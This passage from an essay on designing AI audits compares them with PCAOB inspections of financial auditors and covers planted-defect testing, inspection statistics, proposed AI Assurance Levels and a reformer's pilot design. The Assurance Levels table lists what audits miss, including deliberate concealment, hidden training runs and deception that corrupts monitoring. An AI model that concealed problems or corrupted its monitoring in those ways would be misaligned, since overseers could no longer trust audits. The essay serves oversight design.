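With p = 0.6, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the auditor may miss most defects of this kind or catch more than three quarters of them.

Now suppose the auditor gets better access and finds 16 of 20 new defects. The four extra finds could easily be luck. The testers would need about 80 defects before the change and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 60% to 80%. They should also include systems with no defect, because an auditor that flags everything would find every defect.

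Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. Whoever plants a defect has to think of it first, and an auditor with similar training will probably think of it too. A planted defect is often a single change, such as one line of code that turns off a log, while a real one may come from several settings that each look harmless. An engineer may also sincerely explain that the odd behaviour caused by a real defect is normal. The 60% therefore probably overstates how well the auditor would find real defects. Testers can make the exercise more realistic by restoring real defects that developers have already fixed, if the auditor hasn't heard about them.

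Comparisons over time are more trustworthy than the rate itself, as long as the two sets of defects are equally difficult.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The PCAOB says it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose which completed audits to examine, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no influence over the choice. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the team. If they suspect a deficiency, they describe it to the firm in writing and consider the firm's reply before including the deficiency in a report.

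Part I.A of the report covers audits in which the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. This part is public and names the firm but not the client, although Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* notes that clients usually find out. Unfixed criticisms of the firm's quality control become public only after the 12-month deadline has passed and the PCAOB has judged the fixes. That judgement has taken between four months and three years, according to PCAOB staff slides.

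An auditor's opinion can be right even when inspectors find a deficiency in the audit. NACD, an association of American company directors, reports that inspectors found deficiencies in 31% of 4,668 audits, but that inspections have confirmed the largest firms' opinions 99% of the time since 2009. However, inspectors don't have direct access to the client's books and often can't tell whether its accounts are wrong, so some of the confirmed opinions may have been wrong.

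Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
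| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

### Better audits or softer inspectors?

The fall to 8% could mean that audits improved or that the PCAOB became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that leniency is the cause. It calculates, with an AI model's help, that such a fall would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The calculation makes chance very unlikely but doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right.

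The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board issues it. The Big Four's 2026 reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The blog suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings, but labels this as speculation.

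Other evidence is mixed. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors usually do their fieldwork between April and August, so they had probably finished most of it well before the new chair took office in February 2026. Ho and Flook also report that preliminary findings had already suggested an improvement. But CPAB (2026), Canada's audit regulator, found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, barely below 24% the year before. The comparison is loose because the Canadian figure includes many smaller firms. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) counts a third fewer American enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, which is consistent with a more lenient approach.

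The public can't answer the question because the drafts are confidential. A body that oversees AI evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing how many draft findings its leaders removed each year and why, without naming anyone.

The PCAOB may soon make comparisons over time even harder. Its staff have discussed replacing the Part I.A category with a severity scale and inspecting fewer audits at firms that seem less risky. If inspectors found no deficiencies in 64 randomly chosen audits, they could be 95% confident that the firm's true deficiency rate was below about 5%, but with 10 audits that limit would rise to about 26%. Grading the same audits both ways for a year would show how much of any later change came from the new scale.

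The plan also shows how two reforms can interact. *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (Vien) reports that the PCAOB's chair wants inspections to focus less on individual files and more on firms' own quality-control systems. According to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026), the PCAOB also proposed in June 2026 to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate those systems. Each change might be reasonable alone, but together they would make inspectors rely more on systems that fewer outsiders had checked.

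### Did inspections improve audits?

Research suggests that inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, improved audits, mainly because auditors respond to criticism. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared audit firms with one another and over time. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls (a company's safeguards against errors in its accounts), the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions. DeFond and Lennox's 2015 working paper found that the clients who received these opinions deserved them, so the auditors weren't just being harsher with everyone. Audit fees also rose.

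This test is a good model for AI audits because it checks whether the auditors' opinions were right, not just whether more of them were adverse.

Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 audit inspectors in 20 countries. A large majority thought auditors often changed their procedures in response to inspectors' feedback, and the inspectors thought auditors did so to avoid public criticism and enforcement. Inspectors have an obvious reason to think well of inspection, so the survey is better evidence of how inspection works than of how well it works.

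Clients seem to respond less. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied 483 inspection reports and found that audit firms with negative reports did not lose market share, according to CFO. But the heads of companies' audit committees told the PCAOB in 2025 that inspection reports remain important when they evaluate auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. Clients' behavior is stronger evidence than what they tell a regulator, although it may have changed since the study. An AI oversight body therefore shouldn't count on customers to punish a weak evaluator.

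### Raising several features together

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, each of which raises access, duration and scrutiny together. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
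| 2 | Months or more; some model internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

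Introducing features as a package solves part of the second-best problem. It works well for features that depend on each other, since a thousand internal documents are of little use to an auditor with only four days to read them. It also discourages a developer from offering one impressive feature and calling the result a thorough audit.

But a package can still contain features that work against each other. Brundage and colleagues don't require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor until level 3. If fees follow costs, moving from level 1 to level 2 could double the fee an auditor risks losing by offending the developer, who still pays it. Level 2 also adds cooling-off periods and requires auditors to earn money from varied sources, which would offset some of this risk, but nobody has measured whether they offset enough.

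A real audit may also meet only some of a level's requirements. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for level 2, but level 2 also includes interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Calling such an audit "almost level 2" would not show which part was missing, even though that could be the part that mattered.

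The levels don't cover whether anyone acts on an audit's conclusion. They are also proposals rather than measured results. Researchers could test them by giving one team level 1 access and another level 2 access to systems with the same planted defects. If the second team found hardly any more defects, the extra access would be hard to justify for that kind of defect.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. The dispute over the 8% rate suggests that such a body would itself need protection from political pressure and a way for outsiders to check its work.

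### An order of work for a reformer

A reformer should first find out whether discovery, candour or uptake is failing. Suppose repeat audits suggest that a group of models has 20 serious problems. Evaluators found 12 of them (60% discovery) and reported 11 of those (about 92% candour), and developers fixed 3 of the 11 (about 27% uptake). With the other rates unchanged, raising discovery to 80% would produce about four fixes, while raising uptake to 60% would produce six or seven. Better access for evaluators would therefore help less than making developers respond to the reports.

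The next task is to list the constraints that the reformer can't change and record why. "No law compels access, and the legislature doesn't meet until January" is a real constraint, though it might end in January. "Developers would never accept this" may only be a bargaining position, and treating it as fixed would give developers a veto over the reform.

A reformer should name the features of the audit body's work that the proposed change could affect, and choose a measure for each. Suppose the proposal is to publish any serious finding that a developer hasn't fixed within 90 days. Developers might hand over fewer documents, so the reformer should record the share of evaluators' document requests that they meet. Evaluators might start calling serious problems "moderate" to avoid a quarrel, so a second reader should grade a sample of findings without seeing the first grade.

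A pilot should test the change both alone and in combination with the features most likely to matter. Here publication might work better if developers also had to answer each finding in writing. A trial with four groups could produce results like these invented ones:

| Share of serious findings fixed | No written answer required | Written answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Findings stay private | 27% | 35% |
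| Unfixed findings become public | 30% | 70% |

Publication alone adds 3 percentage points and written answers alone add 8, but together they add 43. A regulator that tried only publication would probably abandon it. The Gujarat trial, by contrast, tested its main changes only in combination, so its results don't separate their effects.

Detecting an interaction between two changes takes about four times as many audits as detecting an equally large effect of one change. Because AI has few leading developers, a pilot would probably have to assign individual audits, rather than whole developers, to the four groups (neither change, each change alone, and both). But if one change is publishing findings, a developer that expects some findings to become public may become more guarded in every audit, including those whose findings stay private. Comparing the groups would then miss this harm. Starting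 publication on different dates at different developers would help to reveal it.

Before the pilot starts, the reformer should write down what would count as failure. Otherwise supporters could call almost any outcome a success, saying that models had become safer if adverse findings fell, or that evaluators had become better at finding problems if they rose. The regulator might agree to drop publication if, after a year, the share of serious findings that developers fix has risen by less than 10 percentage points, or if developers meet fewer than 80% of requests for documents, down from 90%. It should also set a minimum number of findings and extend the pilot, rather than declare a result, if there are fewer. Someone with no stake in the reform should hold the list of planted defects and do the scoring.
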